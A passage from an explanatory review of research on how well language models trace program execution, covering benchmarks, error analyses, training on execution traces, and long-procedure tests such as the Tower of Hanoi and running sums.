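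The task resembles what testers do to exercise a particular part of a program. For some languages, tools can collect the conditions along a path and pass them to an equation solver, a technique called symbolic execution. Wang and colleagues chose Python because it has no well-established tool of this kind.

OpenAI's o4-mini did best, at 65.6%, with two open reasoning models, Qwen3-thinking and DeepSeek-R1, close behind. The best model without a built-in reasoning stage, GPT-4.1, got 46.8%. The paper states no token limit, but o4-mini ran at medium reasoning effort, and DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought averaged about 7,300 tokens per path. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the gap between models with and without built-in reasoning matters more than the top score.

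On paths with fewer than 10 branches, the models without reasoning did about as well as the others. Between 10 and 50 branches, the strongest reasoning models stayed above 60% while the rest fell quickly. Beyond 50, nearly every model was below 40% at most lengths. A constant error rate per branch fits these figures better than it fits the comparison across programs in the previous test. A success rate of 60% at 30 branches implies about 98.3% per branch, which would give 43% at 50 branches and 17% at 103. The fit may be better here because the answer has to satisfy every branch, which leaves less room for shortcuts. It is still rough, because the scores rise and fall on the longest paths.

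The models relied heavily on the labels in the path. When Wang and colleagues removed the loop counters, o4-mini's score dropped from 65.6% to 50.3%. When they also removed the outcome of each branch, o4-mini dropped to 20.0% and DeepSeek-R1 to 13.9%. The path still listed the next statement to run after each branch, which usually reveals the outcome, so a careful person could fill in most of the missing labels before starting on the problem, though the work would be tedious.

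On a second task, reasoning lowered accuracy instead of raising it. The researchers took 120 programs that can crash by dividing by zero and extracted 2,010 possible paths from the code. The model had to say whether each path was valid, impossible, or led to the crash. Always answering that the path led to the crash would score 71.9%. Only Qwen3-235B without reasoning did better, with 82.9%. Its reasoning version scored 29.1% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 36.2%, mainly because both kept labeling crashing paths as impossible.

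Wang and colleagues blame overthinking, in which a model reaches the right answer and then reasons its way to a wrong one. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 recognized that a variable would be zero at a division, but then wrote "But wait" and eventually concluded that the path was impossible. Its accuracy was 46.8% when its chain of thought was shorter than 3,000 tokens and 26.5% when it was longer. Longer chains of thought were also less accurate among paths of similar length, so longer paths needing more thought don't fully explain the difference.

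This may reflect the labels as much as the models. Some paths record an outcome for a branch even though the program crashes while evaluating the branch's condition. Under the instructions, such a path counts as a crash. But no run can follow the path as written, so "impossible" isn't an absurd answer, and a model that thinks for longer has more chances to notice this. The longer chains could also be a sign of confusion rather than its cause.

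The third task used 255 functions from real software projects, each only partly covered by the existing tests. The models saw the whole file and a list of possible paths, and had to write a test without running it. The best model, again o4-mini, wrote tests that ran successfully 53.7% of the time. Its tests raised line coverage from 81.1% to 86.5%, or to 85.9% without the list of paths. The main obstacle was getting a test to run at all, and an agent could try to fix a failing test by running it and reading the error message.

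### Which steps go wrong

Scores don't show which step failed, so Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, read what four reasoning models wrote while predicting the results of 427 short Python programs. The programs averaged 8 lines in one set and 12 in the other. Each was tried on 12 inputs: five ordinary ones, five edge cases such as empty or very long strings, and two invalid ones. The paper states no token limit for the models and doesn't report how many steps the programs took to run.

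The models got between 85% and 98% right, depending on the model and the type of input. They failed nearly twice as often on edge cases as on ordinary inputs. The researchers sorted 1,400 failures from both kinds of input into nine categories. The shares below are based on their combined counts for the four models.

| Type of error | Count | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | 48% | working out 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9 |
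| Indexing | 127 | 9% | running a loop in the wrong direction |
| Misreporting the final output | 116 | 8% | swapping two letters of a correct result when writing it down |
| Skipping statements | 113 | 8% | leaving out an update inside a loop |
| Failing to verify a fact | 99 | 7% | treating 2,639 as prime, although it is 7 × 13 × 29 |
| Misreading the input | 97 | 7% | getting the length of a string wrong |
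| Control flow | 89 | 6% | judging two different characters to be equal in a condition |
| Misjudging a built-in function | 55 | 4% | giving the wrong result for a hash function |
| Hallucination | 34 | 2% | claiming that a slow program would time out |

Taking the wrong branch or misjudging when a loop ends accounts for only 6% of failures. The paper's summary ranks these control-flow errors second, but by its own counts they are seventh. Nearly half the failures are computation errors, and some of those have little to do with following code. One model, for example, made a mistake while combining the bits of two enormous numbers. A good programmer would use a calculator for that, and failing to do it unaided is little evidence of misunderstanding the program.

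The failed programs were also slightly simpler, with an average cyclomatic complexity (roughly, the number of independent routes through the code) of 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the programs that models handled correctly. The October 2026 benchmark likewise found no consistent link between this measure and errors. At least in short programs, the number of branches poorly predicts which ones a model will get wrong.

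Wang and colleagues found a very different mix of errors when they looked for the first mistake in 50 of DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts to find an input. Only one was a calculation error. Thirteen came from misunderstanding library functions, often those that handle queues and similar data structures, and seven from misreading how many times a loop had run. In five cases the model misremembered a branch condition from the path it had read. The arithmetic was probably easier in this task, but the conditions required knowing exactly what each function did. So the errors models make when tracing code depend on what the task demands.

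Abdollahi and colleagues also tested how much a calculator would help. For 439 failures caused by computation errors, they wrote a short Python snippet to get the right value, then gave the model that value and the correct part of its reasoning. Wrong answers fell to 181, a reduction of almost 60%. This overstates what a model could do alone, because people had already found the mistake and chosen the calculation, whereas an agent would first have to realise that the step needed checking. Even when given the right value, the models sometimes failed to use it or made a new error later.

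### When plus means minus

Models have seen vast amounts of code in training, so they may predict what a program does from its resemblance to familiar code, without following its rules. One way to tell the difference is to change the rules. If the instructions say that + means subtraction, a model that follows them will evaluate 10 + 3 as 7, while a model that uses the usual meaning of + will get 13.

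Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on this idea, PLSemanticsBench, which they describe in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They designed a small C-like language and wrote out its complete semantics, the formal rules for how each instruction changes the program state. In one variant they swapped the meanings of familiar operators, such as + and −, or < and >. In another they replaced operators and keywords with characters from an ancient Caucasian script, for which models have no habits to fall back on, and defined them only by the rules in the prompt. A model that can't follow written rules should fail on both variants, while one that follows rules but tends to revert to the usual meanings should do much worse on the swapped operators.

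The table shows how often models gave the correct final value of every variable in programs written by people. The programs had a median of 20 execution steps. The prompt included the rules, and all the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | Normal rules | Unfamiliar symbols | Exchanged operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, with chain of thought | 77% | 48% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1's reasoning distilled into Qwen 32B | 95% | 77% | 3% |
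| QwQ 32B | 98% | 86% | 7% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 98% |

According to the paper's abstract, accuracy reaches up to 90% but drops by as much as 40 to 60 points under changed rules and in more complex programs. The detailed results vary more widely. Two models lost over 90 points when operators were swapped, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost one point. In a separate check, most of the models matched formal rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly, so they could read the notation but had trouble continuing to apply the rules.

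I would be careful about treating a low score here as a fixed inability, though.

QwQ 32B scored 7% with the exchanged operators when the rules were written in one standard notation and 71% when they were written in another. The programs and the exchange were the same, so most of the difference came from the notation.

Programmers do encounter code in which familiar symbols have unfamiliar meanings. Python and C++ let them redefine + for their own data types, and bugs often occur unnoticed where code does something other than what it appears to do. People also read code out of habit. In the experiment by Hansen and colleagues, more experienced participants were more likely to give the answer that a program seemed intended to produce. It is unknown how often programmers would make mistakes if + and − were swapped.

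### Long programs and full traces

Thimmaiah and colleagues repeated the test on two harder sets of programs. One set consisted of contest solutions translated by a language model, and the other came from a random program generator. The scores are again for correct final values under the normal rules.

| Programs | Median lines | Median steps | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini | QwQ 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
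| Written by people | 19 | 20 | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Translated by a model | 106 | 180 | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Randomly generated | 794 | 190 | 69% | 55% | 15% |

The researchers attribute the decline largely to long execution traces and the difficulty of keeping track of state, but their medians suggest that the number of steps is a minor factor. Gemini 2.5 Pro loses 5 points between the first two sets, where the steps increase ninefold, and 25 points between the last two, where the steps barely change. The programs in the last set are longer and more deeply nested, with more dependencies between variables, and most of their code never runs on a given path. The model has to find the right 190 steps in about 800 lines. Random programs also have no recognisable purpose, so a human-written file of the same length might be easier.

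The benchmark's hardest task asks the model for the whole execution trace, which lists every rule in the order in which it applies and the value of every variable after each. A program counts as wrong if any entry is wrong. The researchers used only the simplest set of programs for this task, and only four of the eleven models got any right. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 32% under the normal rules and 35% under each changed version. For a 20-step trace, 35% corresponds to an accuracy of about 95% per step. An answer should take no more than a few thousand tokens, so the models are unlikely to have failed for lack of room.

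Gemini 2.5 Pro nevertheless got the final values right in at least 98% of the same programs, and QwQ 32B got 98% of final values right without getting a single complete trace right. Most of the mistakes in the traces therefore can't have changed the result. The models may have left out a rule, listed two in the wrong order or cited the wrong number while still computing the correct values. Such mistakes matter to anyone checking the model's work from its trace, but 35% underestimates how often the model can follow a short program.

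### Comparing people with models

Of these tests, only *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* includes human scores beside its main results, and it didn't study top programmers. The models' scores aren't directly comparable with the 74% that Peitek and colleagues measured for people on Java snippets, because the programs, time limits and rules about notes differed.

A fair comparison between programmers and models would also have to specify what help each gets. Most programmers could trace the string 00110 on paper in a minute or two. With 1,002 characters they would look for a pattern or give up, and a good programmer might find m × (m + 1). A model with an hour and thousands of tokens can try both tracing and looking for a pattern. Testing people with the same hour, paper and a calculator would show how many of the models' errors come from following code badly and how many come from working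 step by step through inputs that no programmer would trace by hand.

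## Training models on records of program execution

Language models learn to program mostly from source code, which rarely comes with a record of the values it produces when it runs. This gap in the training data might explain why models trace code poorly. Researchers can't check this explanation by testing finished models, so they train one model with execution traces and another without them, then compare the two. They can also see whether the model that traces better writes better programs.

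Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever trained neural networks to execute short programs in 2014, before transformers existed. In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained transformers to write the lines that a Python function executes and the values it computes, which they called scratchpad tracing. This method worked better than predicting the output directly, according to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026).

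### How Code World Model learned from traces

Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team tried this on a far larger scale. *CWM* (2025) describes Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The team collected Python functions from online sources and produced inputs for them, some by random variation and some with another language model. It then ran each function and recorded the local variables before every line, which gave traces for more than 120 million functions. The team also traced solutions to contest problems, dropping any run of more than 10,000 lines, and the automated tests of thousands of software projects.

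Each training text gives the source code first and the trace after it. This function is one of the team's examples with the names changed:

```
def grow(start, n):
    total = start
    for k in range(n):
        total += total * k
    return total
```

For the call grow(1, 3), the loop runs with k = 0, 1 and 2. The table shows the trace without the special markers that separate its parts. Two dots mean that a variable hasn't changed since the previous row.

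| start | n | total | k | Line about to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | | | def grow(start, n): |
| .. | .. | | | total = start |
| .. | .. | 1 | | for k in range(n): |
| .. | .. | .. | 0 | total += total * k |
| .. | .. | .. | .. | for k in range(n): |
| .. | .. | .. | 1 | total += total * k |
| .. | .. | 2 | .. | for k in range(n): |
| .. | .. | .. | 2 | total += total * k |
| .. | .. | 6 | .. | for k in range(n): |
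| .. | .. | .. | .. | return total |

The trace ends with the returned value, 6. The model learns to continue such traces one token at a time, so it has to predict both how each line changes the variables and which line runs next.

Code World Model was first trained on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, then on another 5 trillion, 30% of which came from execution traces, from records of agents working on software projects, and from similar data. The team then fine-tuned the model on example answers and finished with reinforcement learning on contest problems, mathematics and bug fixing.

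### Better tracing, unchanged bug fixing

To find out what each kind of data contributed, Meta's team trained smaller models with 8 billion parameters. The models were trained on the same first 6 trillion tokens and differed only in the last trillion. The table gives their scores on CRUXEval's short Python functions and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in Python projects. To solve each problem, an agent has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass.

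| Special data in the last trillion tokens | CRUXEval outputs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| none | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| proposed code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| the same, plus execution traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| the same, plus traces and agent records | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Adding execution traces to the training data raised output prediction scores by 29 points, so much of the weakness on short functions came from a lack of such training. However, the model did not fix more bugs than before.

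One reason may be that an agent on SWE-bench Verified can run the code, so it has less need to predict what the code will do. The result doesn't rule out a small benefit, since chance alone can move a score on 500 tasks by about two points. The same uncertainty applies to the gain from agent records. The models were also weak, failing four tasks in five. A stronger agent might fail for other reasons, some of which better tracing could fix. The full Code World Model solved 53.9% of the tasks in a single attempt, but the team didn't train a version of that size without traces to compare it with.

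Predicting whether a program will ever stop is closer to tracing, but training on traces gave no visible advantage there either. On 230 small programs, Code World Model and Qwen3-32B, a general reasoning model of the same size, both scored about 94% when they reasoned first. Without reasoning first, Qwen3-32B scored 49% and Code World Model 37%.

### Reasoning in words or writing out the trace

The finished Code World Model predicted 94.3% of CRUXEval outputs correctly when it reasoned in ordinary language, and 87.7% when it wrote out the full execution trace. The reasoning averaged 1,164 tokens, and the traces averaged 497.

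Before reinforcement learning, the model scored higher with traces (87.3%) than with language (83.3%). Reinforcement learning raised the language score by 11 points and barely changed the trace score, probably because it rewarded the model for solving problems after reasoning freely in words, and never for getting a trace right. Free reasoning also lets the model recheck a doubtful step, while the trace format has one entry per line and no room for corrections, so a wrong value in one row carries into the next. Meta's team didn't compare the two at equal length, so nobody knows how much of the gap comes from the extra tokens.

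The trace results allow a rough estimate of step accuracy. One state and one line together take about 23 tokens, so an average trace has around 20 steps. If errors are independent, getting 87.7% of outputs correct over 20 steps implies about 99.3% accuracy per step and a 50% horizon, the length at which half of traces would be error-free, of roughly 100 steps. This estimate is somewhat high because some outputs are correct despite a wrong intermediate value. The step accuracy is far above the 90% per line estimated for people working in their heads, but those people couldn't write anything down.

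### Simulating a program in order to correct it

Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, tried to avoid the rigid format. They had a language model rewrite traces as plain explanations, which can cover a repetitive loop briefly, and discarded every explanation that ended in the wrong output, leaving about 80 million. Fine-tuning on these explanations raised the CRUXEval output score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 48.5% to 75.5%, but its scores on three code-writing benchmarks changed by less than a point. A second team, with different models and data, thus also found that better tracing didn't by itself improve programming.

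The next stage was reinforcement learning, which rewarded a model for correctly predicting a contest program's output. Models learned a lot this way even without traces. On one set of contest programs, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 79.7% with prior training on the explanations and 75.7% without it. Maimon and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of Code World Model on the explanations. It predicted 30.3% of these outputs correctly before reinforcement learning and 89.6% after. Training on traces of mostly simple functions evidently wasn't enough for harder programs.

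Maimon and colleagues then had the model use this skill to check its own solutions to contest problems. The model writes a solution, predicts what it would print for the problem's example inputs, and compares its predictions with the expected outputs. It then either submits the solution or writes a new one. In one case, the problem allowed pressing Backspace on an empty line, which does nothing, but the model's program did not account for this. The model predicted that its program would print NO for all four examples, although two should have been YES. It then found the omission and corrected it.

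The table shows how often the submitted solutions passed hidden tests. All three versions started from the same base model and used reinforcement learning.

| How the model checks its solution | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| no separate check | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| by predicting the outputs | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| by running the program | 65.3% | 63.8% |

Predicting the outputs improved results about half as much as running the program did. Both kinds of checking had an advantage in this comparison because the model could write up to ten solutions, though it averaged 3.3 rounds. Training was essential. When Maimon and colleagues tried the same procedure on Qwen3-32B without training it for the purpose, its CodeContests score fell by 10.6 points, apparently because it predicted outputs badly and ignored the results.

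On CodeContests, the trained model corrected a wrong solution for 10.4% of problems but broke a correct one for 5.0%, which offset almost half of the corrections.

These results are the best evidence here that tracing skill can improve the code a model writes, but the improvement is small and depends on a procedure built around that skill. For a contest program that runs in seconds, running it is better than having a model trace it. Maimon and colleagues intend the method for cases such as code with missing parts or machine-learning jobs that take hours, but they tested it only on single-file contest programs. They name heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers, as its main weakness.

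### Jumping over code

Programmers using a debugger rarely step through every line, so Beck and colleagues trained language models, which they call neural debuggers, to predict the result of a debugger command. The command can step into a function, step over it, go to the end of the current function, or continue to a chosen line. To make the training data, they arranged each trace from Code World Model's dataset as a tree of function calls and chose random commands. They paired each command with the program state it leads to, so the model often had to skip over many lines at once.

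After training on 50 billion tokens of this data, Code World Model jumped straight to the end of a CRUXEval function and gave the right result 77.9% of the time, up from 58.1% for the original model. When the command named the line to jump to, the score was 83.2%, not far below the 87.7% for a full written trace. Training can therefore teach a model to work out the results of many short functions without writing any of the steps.

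A network's fixed number of layers should limit how far such jumps can go. Beck and colleagues tested this by varying how much of the true trace the model saw before it had to jump to the end. Accuracy fell as the model had to skip a larger share of the states, and fell faster for a small 1.8-billion-parameter model. Differences between programs can't explain the decline, unlike in several of the earlier tests, because the same functions appeared with jumps of different lengths.

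Most of the remaining errors were wrong values. The models predicted the next line much more reliably than they predicted values. This fits Abdollahi and colleagues' finding that control flow caused few of the failures on short programs. Beck and colleagues did not test whether a neural debugger helps a model repair programs.

### Traces that cover every input

Each of these traces records what happens for one input. Symbolic execution, which collects the conditions along each path, can cover many inputs in a single analysis. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) used it to train a model to find faults in C programs.

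Soteria, a symbolic execution tool, produced roughly 34,000 usable traces from about a million C files. The training set consisted of 3,208 of these traces, in which Soteria had proved that a fault occurs on every possible input. Training Qwen3-8B on them took about ten minutes on eight processors.

In each test task, the model read a C program and decided whether it had a certain property, such as always stopping or never reading memory outside an array. The 500 tasks came from a competition for verification tools, and in half of them the program violated the property. In one program, a loop searches an array of 1,024 random numbers for the first zero. If there is no zero, the program reads one position past the end of the array before it checks whether it should stop. The original model called this program safe in all eight attempts, while the trained model found the fault in all four.

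Overall, the original model detected 49.4% of violations without a chain of thought and 48.0% with one. Training on traces raised detection to 56.7% without a chain of thought and 67.3% with one. Training on the same C files without their traces lowered detection to 40.2%, so the gain didn't come from training on more C. The trace-trained model also improved at judging whether programs stop, which Soteria doesn't check.

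After training, the model correctly cleared 78.0% of sound programs, down from 90.7%, mostly because it ran out of tokens before giving a verdict. When it did finish, it cleared sound programs about as often as before, so it hadn't simply become more inclined to report faults.

Some results make the method look fragile. Detection fell to 39.9% when Bayer and colleagues trained on all 34,000 traces, and to 33.2% when they removed the formatting tags from the selected traces and let the model write a chain of thought. The second drop was largely because many answers never reached a verdict. They tested all 28 configurations on the same 500 tasks, which inflates the best score, though luck alone can't explain a gain of 18 points. They also didn't test whether the model had become better at writing code.

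### Longer programs after training

Bayer and colleagues also report how detection changes with the length of the program.

| Qwen3-8B | Up to 25 lines | 101 to 200 lines |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 80.8% | 30.4% |
| after training | 91.7% | 57.1% |

Training helped most on the longer programs, and the drop shrank from about 50 points to 35. The formula for multiplying errors suggests that the model did not become less sensitive to length, despite the smaller drop. If finding a violation takes a series of steps that must all succeed, the success rate is e^(−r), where r is the expected number of errors.

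Training reduced r from 0.21 to 0.09 for the short programs and from 1.19 to 0.56 for the longer ones, a drop of a little more than half in each case. After training, r was still about six times as large for the longer programs. This is what one would expect if the model made fewer errors per step but errors accumulated as before. The calculation is rough, since the longer group contains only a few dozen violations and a yes-or-no answer can be right by luck.

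A larger token limit wouldn't remove the decline. With three times as many tokens, overall accuracy on the 500 tasks rose by only 1.8 points. More capable models decline less, but not to zero. Without a chain of thought, Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer models, detected 92.0% of all violations but 77.7% of those in programs of 101 to 200 lines. *CWM* reports a similar pattern on a different task, in which models read the history of changes to a file and write out its final version. Every model tested, including Code World Model, did worse on longer histories.

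A program's line count doesn't measure the length of its code paths, however, and a longer program also has more paths where a fault could lie. When Bayer and colleagues had a model sort the mistakes of 14 untrained models, the most common reason for missing a violation (44%) was overlooking the case that triggers it. So the decline may come partly from failing to find the right path, and only partly from errors in following it. To measure only the errors in following a path, researchers have to tell the model exactly which steps to take.

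## Tests of long procedures when the plan is given

A puzzle with a well-known method can separate the ability to carry out steps from the ability to choose them. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The same method works for any number of disks, but the shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

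In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple asked reasoning models to write the complete list of moves without tools. They ran each model 25 times at each number of disks. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move meant failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle nearly every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with a few more their scores were close to zero. Their chains of thought grew longer as the puzzle grew, until about the point where accuracy collapsed, and then became shorter, although most of the models had plenty of tokens left.

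Shojaee and colleagues then added the method to the prompt as short pseudocode. Accuracy collapsed at about the same number of disks as before. They concluded that the models have trouble both finding and executing logical steps.

The collapse looks abrupt partly because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the probability of success. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of attempts, which implies that it got about 99.3% of moves right if its errors were independent. The same accuracy per move would give 81% success with five disks, 43% with seven and 3% with nine. A model whose accuracy stayed constant throughout the puzzle would therefore still go from mostly succeeding with five disks to almost always failing with nine.

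The supplied method was also awkward to follow by hand because it is recursive. To move eight disks, it first moves seven, and to do that it first moves six. The model has to keep track of which of these unfinished jobs it is doing, and a bare list of moves doesn't show where the disks are. Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with a puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap places, and again found no improvement. The method supplied for that puzzle was to try every possible move and back out of dead ends. A model that followed it would still have had to search for the solution, so this result is weak evidence about how well models execute a plan.

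### Output limits, impossible puzzles and execution errors

Critics soon replied that the test measured something other than reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributes the failures to the requirement to list every move. It describes a preliminary test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and two other models wrote a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens. The models can evidently produce the method, perhaps from memory, since Shojaee and colleagues point out that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. Writing such a program is not evidence that a model can carry out its steps.

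The 64,000-token output limit can explain only some of the failures. If one move takes about ten tokens, the solution for eight disks needs roughly 2,600 tokens, far below the limit. The solution for twelve disks needs about 41,000, and the prompt also told models to include complete lists of moves in their chain of thought. Two copies would exceed the limit, so the scores at twelve disks are weak evidence of how well models follow the procedure. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger sizes and showed that the first wrong move usually comes early, around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten.

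They also tested whether random token selection caused the errors. Models normally pick each token partly at random, and over thousands of tokens one unlikely choice could spoil the list. When DeepSeek-R1 always took the most probable token, it did slightly worse, failing completely at eight disks. At least some of its errors therefore occur even when it picks the most probable token, and repeating the attempt wouldn't necessarily remove them.

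*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raises another objection, that some cases of a river-crossing puzzle, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues removed the cases with six or more pairs, but noted that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong by the fourth move. Nobody had given it a method for this puzzle, and an error that early looks more like a failure to plan than the result of a risk of error that builds up over a long procedure.

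Sinha and colleagues argue that the models know the plan for the Tower of Hanoi, because they follow it correctly for many moves before making a mistake in executing it. The calculation for DeepSeek-R1 fits this explanation, but the shrinking chains of thought count against it, since a model that only makes occasional mistakes should write more when the puzzle is longer.

### A running sum with every step supplied

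Sinha and colleagues designed a test that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in it. Each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. If river is 40, chair is −15 and bread is 62, and the words arrive in that order, the correct replies are 40, 25 and 87. The model never has to remember the total, because its previous reply is still in the context window.

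They tested this on seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answering without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Qwen3-32B stayed correct the longest, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Its step accuracy must have fallen along the way, because it started close to 100%, and a constant accuracy would have to be about 95.5% to produce that result.

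An early mistake could make every later total wrong, as in the x = 7 example, even if the model made no other mistakes. To exclude this effect, Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model had added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still declined from turn to turn.

Larger models lasted for more turns, even though the task requires no knowledge beyond the prompt and the smaller models could already do a single step. Size seems to make models more consistent at work they can already do.

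### Planting errors in the history

Accuracy could have declined because the conversation was long or because mistakes had built up in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

When all the artificial replies were correct, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so a long history reduces accuracy even when it contains no mistakes to copy. When the history was just as long but contained wrong totals, accuracy fell further, and it kept falling as the share of wrong totals rose. Because the length was the same, the planted errors must have caused this extra drop, which is the self-conditioning effect.

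Larger models could handle longer tasks, but size did not help with self-conditioning, the tendency to make more errors after earlier ones. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors. This is possibly because training teaches a model to continue text in the way that best fits what came before, so wrong sums in the history make another wrong sum more likely.

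The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models when reasoning was switched on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another possible reason is that the models no longer have access to their chains of thought from earlier turns, so they approach each turn afresh.

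The chains of thought contained no references to earlier answers, which suggests that the models added up all the numbers again from the start. If so, they avoided the planted errors by ignoring those answers. That works for a sum of 100 numbers, but an agent that has made 100 changes to a program can't redo all of them at every step, so its reasoning may protect it less from earlier errors.

Sinha and colleagues also tried to fix self-conditioning by telling models to recheck the previous total before each new turn. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the rechecking used up their context window and accuracy then fell sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, because the latest total contains everything it needs. But an early decision in a programming project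 may matter much later, so a harness can't delete the history as freely.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in records of agents that had failed at more realistic tasks. They judged that about 20% of failures resembled it on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools such as web search. The figure was 33% on WebShop, an online shopping task, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. These judgements are rough and were based on other people's notes on each failure. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know the right action, and the two explanations can't be distinguished without planting errors.

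### How many steps fit in one answer

In another version of the test, the model gets all the words at once and gives only the final total. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't do this for more than six words. The table shows the results for four reasoning models, with the step accuracy that the horizon formula would imply.

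| Model | Words at 80% success | Implied accuracy per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 got through 18 times as many words as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although their implied accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. All four models are from 2025, and their successors may well get through more words.

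Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a sum is an imperfect test of following steps in order, because a network of fixed depth can in theory add all the numbers in parallel. Current models evidently haven't learned to do this for long lists, but a future model might, and a high score would then be little evidence that it could follow longer chains of dependent steps. The turn-by-turn version avoids this problem because the model receives only one word at a time.

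They therefore tried multiplying 2×2 matrices (small grids of numbers), whose product depends on their order. Without a chain of thought, no model could multiply even two, while reasoning models could multiply considerably more. This test has a different weakness, which is that the numbers in the product keep getting longer. The arithmetic therefore gets harder with each step, and a model may fail at it even if it never loses its place.

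### Writing out every step of a program

The running sum repeats a single operation, whereas most programs mix several and choose between branches. *L0-Reasoning Bench* (Sun, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write complete execution traces of Python functions. A program generated the functions from a few simple elements: addition, subtraction, equality tests, lists, branches and loops. Sun and colleagues left out multiplication and even "less than" because models did not carry them out reliably.

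Each step of the trace gave the line number and, if a variable changed, its new value. The prompt included four correct traces of the same function on other inputs to show what a trace should look like. The test used four groups of 500 examples, with traces averaging 13, 80, 164 and 246 steps. A trace counted as correct only if every step was right.

| Model | Reasoning | One attempt | Most common of 31 answers |
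|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | on | 95.1% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | off | 86.1% | not tested |
| o1 | on | 92.0% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | on | 91.5% | 97.4% |
| QwQ-32B | on | 86.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4o | off | 76.4% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B | off | 63.0% | 73.1% |

These models are from early 2025 or before, yet they do much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did on the traces used by Thimmaiah and colleagues, which are typically shorter. This supports the suspicion that many of Gemini's failures on those traces came from having to cite formal rules.

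Every model did worse on longer traces. QwQ-32B got over 95% right in the shortest group and 82% in the longest. At a constant accuracy per step, a model that got 96% right over 13 steps would get only 46% right over 246, so errors seem to accumulate more slowly than the short traces would suggest. However, Sun and colleagues limited reasoning models' output to 20 times the length of the correct trace, or only about 2,000 tokens for a short trace. QwQ-32B may have failed some short traces because it reached this limit, in which case those results understate its accuracy per step.

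On procedures averaging 126 steps, GPT-4o completed an average of 112 before its first error, but it often skipped steps near the end.

Adding more worked examples to the prompt sometimes lowered scores. On traces averaging 164 steps, Llama 3.1 70B scored 46.6% with 16 examples and 39.9% with 32, although the longer prompt filled only half of its context window. All the examples were correct, so the drop can't be due to self-conditioning and is probably due to the prompt's length alone.

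### Chains of rules in Prolog

More recent models still have trouble when the steps are scattered through a long text. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) used Prolog, a language in which programs consist of facts and rules. A rule might state that p(X, Y) is true if q(Y, X) and s(X) are both true. To prove p(a, b), the model has to prove q(b, a), with the arguments swapped, and s(a). Each of these may depend on another rule, and so on until the model reaches facts listed in the program.

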